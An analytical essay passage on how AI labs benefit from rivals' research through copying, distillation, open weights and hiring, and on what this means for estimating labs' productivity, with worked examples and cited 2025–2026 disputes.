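Epoch AI argues that copying can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. This argument depends on how much each lab gains from a new method. If the method helps a small lab and a large lab equally, the large lab is still ten times ahead, so copying closes the gap only if the small lab gains much more.

The spillover equation shows how much more it might gain. Suppose three leading labs each do ten units of research, a small lab does one, and all of them can use each other's results. The small lab's pool is 30 units. Each leader's pool is 21, because the leaders also learn from one another and from the small lab. With the earlier illustrative values of b = 0.3 and c = 0.7, the small lab's efficiency relative to a leader's is

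(1/10)^0.3 × (30/21)^0.7 = 0.64

The small lab is less efficient than the leaders, although it can read everything they write. Even if a lab's own research had no effect on its efficiency (b = 0 and c = 1), the small lab would be only 1.4 times as efficient as the leaders. With a tenth of their compute, it needs to be ten times as efficient to match them.

A single leader gains less from spillovers because it has few other labs to learn from. With one leader and one small lab, the small lab's pool is ten times the size of the leader's, and the same values make the small lab 2.5 times as efficient as the leader. Small labs therefore gain most from copying when one lab has pulled ahead of all the others, as OpenAI briefly had with reasoning models.

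Some evidence suggests that even this calculation is too favorable to small labs. Epoch AI points out that large labs gain more from scale-dependent methods such as the transformer, and can afford to hire researchers away from smaller labs. Large labs also copy smaller ones. Amodei expected American labs to adopt any of DeepSeek's innovations they had not already found.

Epoch AI also makes a weaker argument, citing research on American firms in which 10 percent more outside research raises a firm's market value by only 2 to 3 percent. It acknowledges that this is not directly comparable. Market value is a poor guide to what a firm has learned, and a lab that has fallen far behind may have access to many times as much outside research as its own, rather than 10 percent more.

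Epoch AI doesn't rule out that a small lab could overcome a tenfold gap with a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. But it notes that OpenAI, which has more compute than most labs, developed reasoning models, and that OpenAI and Google also developed the modern transformer-based language model and scaling laws.

### How much labs still publish

The calculation assumes that labs can use everything their rivals discover. That was never true, and some labs have become more secretive. It's hard to say how much they have cut back on publishing research, because unpublished papers usually leave no trace. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is about model weights and reasoning text.

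OpenAI had a good reason to hide o1's reasoning, because anyone who could collect it could have skipped much of the research behind the model. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 other examples while making R1. Epoch AI thinks this shows that a limited amount of training on reasoning text can turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner.

Meta has moved away from openness, though not consistently. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta had reportedly discussed abandoning its largest Llama 4 model in favour of a closed one, and planned to keep its next generation closed at first and release open versions "eventually". Alibaba publishes the weights of most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024.

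Other labs became more open after R1. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason, although it may have returned to closed weights with ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek also disclosed more over time. The revised R1 paper includes batch sizes that Epoch AI had to guess, and acknowledges that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include these answers deliberately, but V3 may still have learned from them.

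Barnett could trace V3's methods to their sources only because DeepSeek had described them, and nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for o1. Spillover estimates that rely on publications will therefore be least reliable for frontier labs, where researchers can still carry ideas from one closed lab to another.

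## Training on another lab's model: distillation and open weights

Distillation and open weights both let a lab benefit from a rival's model without learning how the rival trained it. In both cases, the lab uses an input that another company paid for, and its compute figures usually omit that input, as Microsoft's did for its Phi models.

### The 2026 dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) of training on the outputs of its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

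| Lab | Alleged exchanges | What the lab allegedly sought | Rough amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | 1.5 billion tokens |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | 34 billion tokens |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 130 billion tokens |

The last column assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. DeepSeek is the best known of the three labs but accounts for less than 1 percent of the alleged exchanges. Some of the text may never have become training examples, because DeepSeek allegedly also used Claude to grade answers during reinforcement learning.

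Anthropic says it identified the labs from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' reports of the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

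Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also competes with the accused labs, and it used the same post to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, reports that OpenAI had made similar allegations to a committee of the US House of Representatives earlier that month. CNN, which published Liu's article, asked all three Chinese labs for comment and printed no reply.

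In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet seen, in a letter obtained by Reuters. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. In July, researchers publicly questioned US claims about Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they cited a lack of evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

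In September, US agencies including the National Security Agency issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models. China's commerce ministry replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The spokesperson also described distillation as a common practice that American companies use too, which is not quite the same as denying that Chinese labs did it.

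By then Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs. But as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI. A count of exchanges measures input. To correct a lab's productivity residual, an analyst would need to know how much worse the lab's model would have been without those exchanges.

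Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, made a similar point in April. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) saw strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. She could not tell from public information how large a role distillation plays, but she thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs follow American ones so quickly. She considered several other factors at least as important, including genuine innovation by Chinese researchers.

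Part of her reasoning is that distillation mainly supplies training data, so the borrower still needs a base model, chips and a working training process. Toner distinguishes this data from finished models, algorithms and hardware designs, which a lab might also lose to a rival. The distinction is useful for productivity accounting too. Someone who obtains a rival's finished model gets the benefit of the compute used to make it. An algorithmic secret, which Toner says may fit in a single sentence, is a research spillover in the usual sense. Copied training data is an unmeasured input, like the data that labs buy from outside experts. The model, the algorithm and the data all raise the borrower's residual, but only the algorithm is an advance in methods.

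Borrowing between labs may go both ways. Epoch AI mentions attempts to trace models' ancestry from the words and phrases they overuse. One reading of the results is that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

### How much a teacher saves

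The best public data on what a student model gains come from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train several smaller models. Epoch AI compares four of them, all based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
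| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student comes close to R1 on all three tests. The smallest still does well on MATH, but its AIME score is nearly two-thirds lower than R1's, and its GPQA score is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. An analyst who looked only at MATH would conclude that distillation makes model size almost irrelevant.

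Distillation added very little to the student's total training compute, however much it changed the student's scores. Epoch AI puts the distillation data at 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. If the 14B student saw each example once, the usual formula gives 6 × 14 billion × 4 billion, or 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP. Alibaba had used about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original Qwen model, nearly 5,000 times as much.

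It is slightly unclear whether the Qwen students learned from R1's text or from its token probabilities. Researchers originally used "distillation" to mean training a student to match the probability that a teacher gives to every possible next token, as Nvidia did with Minitron. An outsider who can only send questions to a closed model usually gets finished text, which contains less information. Epoch AI says in one note that the Qwen students had R1's full probabilities, but in another it describes the 800,000 examples. Text is much more likely, because DeepSeek used the same number of examples to fine-tune V3, and because R1 and Qwen divide text into tokens differently, which makes it hard to transfer probabilities between them. If the students did learn from text, their results are a reasonable guide to what a lab could achieve with a closed rival's answers, provided those answers include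 the reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the students outperform the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models. This comparison probably overstates R1's own contribution, because the instruction-tuned versions were not reasoning models and Alibaba could have taught them to reason by other means. A fairer test would compare each student with the same Qwen model after reinforcement learning that cost the same.

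Epoch AI instead estimates how much initial training the students saved, which was several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. Because these estimates differ so much, Epoch AI also looked for models that keep about 95 percent of a stronger model's performance across many kinds of task, and found two rough comparisons.

Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on one-sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats 6x as an upper limit on how much distillation reduced the training needed. This is reasonable if the rival models were trained without distillation, but if they also trained on stronger models' outputs, the comparison could understate the reduction because it measures only the difference between distilled models.

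OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. In head-to-head votes, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. The gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is also modest, with GPT-5 at 150.0 and GPT-5 mini at 145.6. But mini models, like Microsoft's Phi models, often do much worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts.

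Based on this, Epoch AI "weakly" expects distillation to save several times the compute, but probably not ten times. Olmo 3 saved training tokens while the mini models saved parameters, so the two comparisons measure different things and a more precise number would be hard to defend.

Epoch AI also doubts that distillation could replace a lab's own training. It would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Lambert points out that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, so a lab with good teaching data would still have to build and pay for that.

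### Starting from published weights

A lab that starts from another lab's open weights inherits much more than one that trains on a few billion tokens of another model's output. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a popular code editor, released a coding model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users found references to Kimi in the product, and that Cursor then confirmed it had started from Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as part of an authorized commercial partnership.

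Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains what the company added. It first trained Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of text made up mostly of code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a close imitation of the Cursor editor. The report compares the finished model with the one Cursor started from:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, as its developer reported | Composer 2 |
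|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |

How much Cursor contributed depends on the test. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work, Composer's gain over Kimi is 25 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software, the gain is 8.6 points using Cursor's measurement of Kimi and 0.7 points using Moonshot's. Cursor trained Composer in the same software it used for testing, which presumably helped Composer more than Kimi.

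Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, told users that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into its base model, a Kimi checkpoint. Composer 2.5 used the same checkpoint, but according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85 percent of its compute went into additional training, which leaves 15 percent for Kimi.

Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If that is a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, the total is about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor supplied 1.7 × 10^25. Counting only Cursor's part would overstate its efficiency by a third for Composer 2 and by 18 percent for Composer 2.5.

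These corrections are small by the standards of this field, but the share of compute understates what Cursor inherited. It excludes the experiments Moonshot ran to find a good design and the work it did to assemble Kimi's training data. Cursor also did some of its research on an open model from Alibaba. To test whether more training on code would help later, it gave a small Qwen model three different amounts of that training, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. Without open weights, Cursor would first have had to train a small model of its own.

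Cursor also used methods from DeepSeek. Its reinforcement learning is a modified form of GRPO, and Composer uses multi-head latent attention. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot distilled Claude, Composer may have benefited indirectly from Claude, though Anthropic did not say which Kimi models it meant.

Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times more total compute. An analyst who had left Kimi out of Cursor's earlier inputs would see Cursor's measured efficiency fall only because it now trains its own base model.

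### Whose compute is it?

Suppose a student model trained with 10^25 FLOP matches a model that would need 4 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch. The lab's accounts show a fourfold gain in efficiency. Suppose also that the teacher took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the analyst charges the student with a share w of the teacher's compute, the gain becomes

gain = 4 / (1 + 6w)

with compute in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Share of the teacher charged to the student | Total compute (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
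|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10^25 | 4x |
| One twentieth | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.1x |
| One sixth | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2x |
| Half | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1x |
| All | 7.0 × 10^25 | 0.57x |

The same student model can look four times as efficient as a model trained from scratch, or little more than half as efficient. The right figure depends on what the analyst wants to know.

Leaving out the teacher's compute gives the right answer for a lab deciding what to do next, because the teacher already exists and the lab can have a good model for a quarter of the usual compute. Counting all of the teacher's compute is right for asking whether the lab could have managed alone, or what would happen if no one trained teachers any more. Counting part of it is a compromise that reflects the teacher's other uses, since a model like Claude also serves millions of paying customers, but there's no obvious rule for choosing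 the share.

Economists normally value a purchased input at its price. Suppose the lab bought 100 billion tokens of answers at $10 per million, an invented price, for $1 million. At the rate DeepSeek reported for V3, the student's own 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17 million. The purchase adds 6 percent to the bill and reduces the gain only from 4x to 3.8x. But the seller set that price for ordinary customers and typically forbids buyers to train competing models, so the price is a poor measure of what the answers are worth as training data.

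For the whole industry, the solution is to count the teacher's compute once. Suppose the leading lab would have trained the teacher anyway, and three followers each want a model of the student's quality. Training all four models from scratch takes 6 + 3 × 4, or 18 units of compute. With distillation it takes 6 + 3 × 1, or 9. The industry gets the same models for half the compute, which is a real gain, but its best model is no better than before.

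Distillation distorts growth rates most when a lab starts or stops using it. Suppose a lab's own methods double its efficiency every year and its research effort also doubles every year, so its true return to research is always 1. One year it begins to use a teacher model that multiplies its efficiency by four. Its efficiency rises eightfold, and the naive method gives a return of 3. The next year it uses an equally helpful teacher, so its efficiency only doubles and the estimate goes back to 1. If the lab then loses access to teachers, it loses the factor of four but still gains a doubling from its own methods, so its efficiency halves and the estimate falls to −1.

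### Why a steady lag does not reveal copying

If open models depend on learning from closed ones, the time they take to catch up could be read as a measure of how quickly research spreads. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or by 8 points on the ECI (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11). Its earlier analysis of January 2023 to October 2025 found a gap of three months, or about 7 points.

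For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test favors open models because ECI scores are uncertain and a statistical tie counts as catching up. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 in November 2025).

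The true lag may be even longer. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimize more for public ones, and that closed labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as it appears on public benchmarks. Part of that difference may arise because outside companies run open models badly during private tests. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, says the ECI tests coding with a simple setup rather than the software that models train in. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later finding that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

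Whatever its exact length, a steady lag is compatible with almost any amount of copying. Suppose the closed labs' compute grows 4x a year and their algorithmic efficiency 3x, so their effective compute (the product of the two) grows 12x. A lag of four months then means that open labs have 12^(1/3), or 2.3, times less effective compute. They could arrive at that gap in very different ways:

| How the open labs work | Compute relative to closed labs | Efficiency relative to closed labs | Lag |
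|---|---|---|---|
| They do all their own research | 2.3 times less | Equal | 4 months |
| They do no research and copy each method nine months late | Equal | 2.3 times less | 4 months |
| They distil from closed models | 10 times less | 4.4 times more | 4 months |

As long as both groups' compute and efficiency keep growing at the same rates, the lag stays at four months in every row, even the top one, where nothing passes between the labs. Chinese labs develop many of the leading open models, and Epoch AI tentatively attributes the stable gap between them and American labs to the gap in total compute, which has not changed much.

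The lag also depends on what companies choose to publish. Alibaba's closed models, for example, don't count, however good they are. If a leading American lab released the weights of its best model, the lag would disappear at once, even though no follower had learned anything.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, though it calls the figure speculative. Less than six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 1.8 points lower on the ECI with one-eleventh of the compute. Ordinary efficiency gains of 3x to 10x a year would account for a factor of 1.7 to 3 of the compute difference over that time. That leaves a factor of roughly 4 to 7, which is about what Epoch AI thinks distillation could save. But Moonshot's own methods, the small difference in scores or an error in the GPT-5 estimate could explain it just as well.

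A change in access would provide better evidence. If closed labs stopped distillation, or kept their strongest models for selected customers, followers who relied on those models should fall further behind, while followers who did their own research should not. The test would work only if relative compute stayed the same, because a growing compute gap could increase the lag even if distillation had never mattered. Epoch AI expects that the gap may grow, because American companies are building data centres at enormous scale while export controls limit the chips that Chinese labs can buy.

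## Meta's hiring of rival researchers in 2025

A lab can also benefit from its rivals' research by hiring the people who did it. Meta tried this on a large scale in 2025, after its own models had fallen behind. Its next models were much better, but Meta was also buying far more chips, so the improvement alone doesn't show how much the recruits' knowledge contributed.

### Whom Meta hired

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Reuters (2025) described its reception as poor. The company also faced claims that it had trained on test questions, which an executive denied (Fortune, 2026). By July, Meta still had no reasoning model, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all had one. It had also lost key Llama researchers to competitors (Fortune, 2025).

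In June, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which supplies training data. The deal brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs* reports that Mark Zuckerberg then announced eleven more recruits in a memo. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, a voice AI start-up, according to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*.

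Several of them had built technology that Meta lacked. In descriptions of their earlier work, reproduced in Siegler's *Zuck's Eleven*, Zuckerberg credited Trapit Bansal with pioneering reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning at OpenAI. The Decoder lists Hongyu Ren as a developer of GPT-4o and o3, and Jack Rae as a contributor to Google's Gemini. Shengjia Zhao, a key researcher on o1, became the division's chief scientist in July. By then, more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit within two months, according to Fortune (2025).

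Nobody outside Meta knows exactly how much the hiring cost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff bonuses of $100 million, and eWeek gives the same figure as the upper limit for signing bonuses. Altman was trying to keep his employees at the time, and Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta, publicly denied receiving such a bonus. In *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Field (2025) put the total spent on hiring in the billions and asked whether Meta could keep its new hires.

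### The Muse models

The new division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. It is a reasoning model and, unlike Llama, has closed weights. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, gave it 52 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. The company's *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked the model behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Life After Llama*, it was weaker in coding and in agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out with software tools.

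Two updates followed within four months. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) compares all three versions with their rivals on the index as it stood in August:

| Model | Developer | Score, August 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Meta | 43 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 51 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 61 |

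The original Muse Spark scored 52 in April and 43 in August because Artificial Analysis had changed the index. On a later version, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* estimates its score at 31. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 54 in August, eleven points more than the original on the same version of the index. Comparing that 54 with the original's 52 in April would make Meta's four-month gain look like two points. Some of the eleven-point gain may have come from spending more compute on each answer, since Muse Spark 1.2 costs more per task than its predecessor.

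Moonshot, a much smaller company, was three points ahead of Meta in August. A lab could evidently reach this level without hiring a team from OpenAI, although Moonshot may have gained from distillation instead.

In October, Meta released a larger model, Muse Wonder. According to ITHome's *Meta 推出基于 Muse Wonder 训练的现有模型专用版本* (2026), Meta trained it on Prometheus, a cluster that draws about a gigawatt. Meta then used the full Muse Wonder to train a small model, Muse Ember. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports that Ember scored 36 on the November index, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which scored 28. As with Nvidia's Minitron, an analyst who counted only Ember's own training would overstate how efficient Meta had become.

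### What a residual for Meta would contain

Outsiders can't calculate Meta's residual. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that Meta has not disclosed the parameter count, architecture, training data or methods of Muse Spark 1.1. Meta's own analysts could calculate the residual, but they would still have trouble interpreting it.

Suppose Meta's algorithmic efficiency triples from one model to the next. With the illustrative coefficients used earlier (0.3 for a lab's own research and 0.7 for its spillover pool), the gain could have come about like this:

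| Change | Effect on Meta's efficiency |
|---|---|
| Meta triples its own research | 3^0.3 = 1.39x |
| Other labs double their research | 2^0.7 = 1.62x |
| The recruits give Meta access to half as much outside research again | 1.5^0.7 = 1.33x |
| All three together | 3x |

Only the 1.33x comes from knowledge the recruits brought. The 1.62x would have reached Meta anyway, through papers, open models and the researchers it already had. The 1.39x comes from Meta's own research, which draws on the recruits' skill, the work of existing staff and the chips both groups use for experiments.

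The effect of Meta's chips is particularly hard to separate from the effect of the hires. Meta's capital spending rose by 84 percent, from $39.2 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025, but this is a poor measure of training compute because it includes buildings and chips for Meta's advertising systems. Even if an analyst knew the training compute and subtracted it, the residual would still include discoveries Meta's researchers made because they could run more experiments. A researcher who left OpenAI might have achieved more at Meta simply by having more chips, or less by having fewer.

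Timing doesn't help separate the effect of the new staff from that of the new spending either, because Meta never had the staff without the spending. Zuckerberg pledged hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres within days of launching the new division, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025).

### When a lab pays for what a recruit knows

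A recruit's pay can cover both the work they will do and what they learned in their last job. Suppose a researcher's skill is worth $5 million to any leading lab, and their knowledge of a former employer's methods would save a rival another $40 million. If only one rival wants to hire them and pays $5 million, it gets the knowledge for free as a pure spillover. If two rivals bid against each other, each should be willing to pay up to $45 million, and bidding should push the pay close to that amount, turning most of the spillover into a purchased input.

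The money Meta pays goes to the researcher and not to the lab that funded the original research, so competition for staff does little to restore that lab's reward for doing research. The lab does keep the knowledge, since its remaining staff know the method and the code is still on its servers. Unlike a chip, a training method can be used by Meta and OpenAI at the same time. But the lab loses the researcher's future work and part of its lead over the rival.

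The former employer may already have been partly compensated through lower wages. Jarle Møen studied Norwegian data in *Is Mobility of Technical Personnel a Source of R&D Spillovers?* (2005) and found that technical staff in research-intensive firms earn less early in their careers and more later, so in effect they pay for what they learn. AI labs probably recover less in this way. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, so they don't seem to be giving up much pay in exchange for training.

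High pay also makes it harder to measure research input. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers who earn $1 million each, and it hires 50 more from rivals at $20 million each. Its headcount rises by 5 percent, but its payroll doubles. If its efficiency also doubles, the naive method gives a return to research of about 14 when the analyst measures input by headcount (ln 2 / ln 1.05) and 1 when the analyst measures it by payroll.

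Counting pay is more accurate than counting researchers when measuring a single lab, because 50 of the best researchers in the field are worth more than 50 average ones. But it creates a new error when measuring the whole industry. If the 50 recruits earned $1 million each at their old labs, the industry's pay bill has risen by $950 million even though the same people are doing the research. An analyst who treats higher pay as more research will underestimate the industry's return. Meta's pay bill would also omit the $14.3 billion for Scale AI, part of which was in effect a payment for Wang and his colleagues.

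In *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility* (2012), Andrey Stoyanov and Nikolay Zubanov followed workers who moved between Danish manufacturers. They found that hiring from more productive firms raised a manufacturer's productivity the next year by an average of 0.35 percent. The gains lasted for several years and were larger when the new workers were more educated or more skilled, or had spent longer at their previous firm.

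The link to time at the previous firm suggests the workers brought knowledge with them, though more productive firms may also employ people who are better in unmeasured ways. The 0.35 percent figure is a poor guide to AI, where efficiency may triple in a year and a lab can hire much of a rival's team at once.

### How much an insider knows

What a recruit can add depends on how much their old lab knows that outsiders don't. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to estimate this in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*. He guessed that the private information he would get from working at a leading lab would be as useful as a crystal ball showing what he would otherwise know 2.5 months later. Lab employees he asked gave a similar median answer.

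If the lead in training methods were also 2.5 months, it would make training 1.3 times as efficient if efficiency improves 3x a year, or 1.6 times if it improves 10x a year. A researcher who left OpenAI in June 2025 would then have known little by mid-September that well-connected outsiders did not, and Muse Spark came out seven months after that. DeepSeek had published a way to train reasoning models in January 2025, before Meta began its recruitment drive. On this view, Meta mainly bought skill and experience, which stay useful longer than secrets.

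However, this is one informed guess about information that helps make AI safe. Shlegeris thinks private knowledge of algorithms and architecture, which a competitor would want most, has mattered least for that purpose. He also starts out unusually well informed, because he talks to lab researchers all the time and often hears good gossip about one lab from friends at another. For someone without such contacts, a job at a lab would be worth more than 2.5 months.

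He also gives examples of secrets that lasted much longer. OpenAI kept the work behind o1 secret for about ten months. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how to balance model size with the amount of training text before DeepMind published its results in 2022. Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other labs knew about reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, which suggests that insiders can misjudge what their rivals know.

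Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put a much higher value on secrets in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series he published in 2024. He argued that stealing American labs' algorithmic secrets would be worth at least as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, so a tenfold advantage amounts to about two years of progress. He also thought the secrets leaked easily, because thousands of people had access to them and researchers talked at parties in San Francisco. He added that a Chinese lab could offer anyone with access $100 million, the same amount that Altman said a year later Meta was offering.

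The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Aschenbrenner was describing the lead American labs could have if they kept their secrets, while Shlegeris was describing the advantage insiders have while information leaks. If researchers give away important methods at parties, no lab can stay two years ahead for long.

Aschenbrenner also expected open models to fall far behind as the leading labs stopped publishing. In 2026 they were still only about four months behind on Epoch AI's measure. This is only weak evidence against his forecast because, as Shlegeris acknowledges, developers of open models can use distillation to make up for worse methods. Meta's recovery doesn't settle the question either, because recruits from OpenAI could at best have taught Meta what OpenAI knew in mid-2025, and nobody outside Meta knows how far behind its methods were.

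### What the law allows

Many of the leading AI labs are in California, where employers can't stop staff from joining a competitor. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) explains that state law voids non-compete agreements, and that since 2024 employees have been able to sue over these agreements even if they signed them in another state. A California court ruled in 2020 that a former employee may use their own knowledge in a new job. Employers can still sue over trade secrets, and companies filed 1,552 such cases in US federal courts in 2025, about 20 percent more than in 2024.

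Elon Musk's xAI tested these limits when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. xAI claimed that eight former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged any misconduct by OpenAI itself.

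xAI tried again with a narrower claim about Xuechen Li, an engineer who had allegedly described its training methods for Grok 4 in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June and barred xAI from refiling it. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI encouraged Li to reveal secrets or knew that he had. Even if he had revealed some, passively receiving them would not be enough to make OpenAI liable. xAI has appealed, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

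The ruling matters for productivity accounting because a lab can learn from people it never hires. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*, OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it obtained no xAI secrets. But if a candidate describes a rival's method in an interview, the lab gains knowledge without adding to its headcount or payroll, and its productivity residual includes the whole gain.

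Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI has gone further, though it concerns consumer devices rather than AI models. Apple accuses former employees of downloading confidential files and asking job candidates to bring in prototypes. In October 2026, OpenAI agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues, without admitting it had taken any. It filed counterclaims on 27 November, stating that 400 people had moved from Apple to OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. The trial is due to begin in July 2027.

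Comparable figures for moves between AI labs are scarce. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its 2025 *State of Tech Talent Report* that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. If people carry useful knowledge with them, Anthropic's residual from those years includes some of the gains from OpenAI's and DeepMind's research. To estimate how much, an analyst would also need to know what each person had worked on and how much of it their new colleagues already knew.

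## Anthropic's measurements of its own research speed

A lab knows most of the figures needed to calculate its own productivity residual, while outsiders have to guess them. Anthropic knows how much compute its experiments use, how many researchers it employs and what it pays them. It doesn't have to reconstruct a training run from a published parameter count, a method that probably misled outsiders about DeepSeek-V3. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect leading labs to track compute meticulously, because the labs plan large training runs months ahead and reserve the hardware. In 2024, many of these labs stopped publishing their figures for initial training.

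Anthropic can also run tests that outsiders can't, such as giving every new version of its model Claude the same research task. Lab-level accounting should therefore be at least as likely to work at Anthropic as anywhere else.

### What Anthropic has counted
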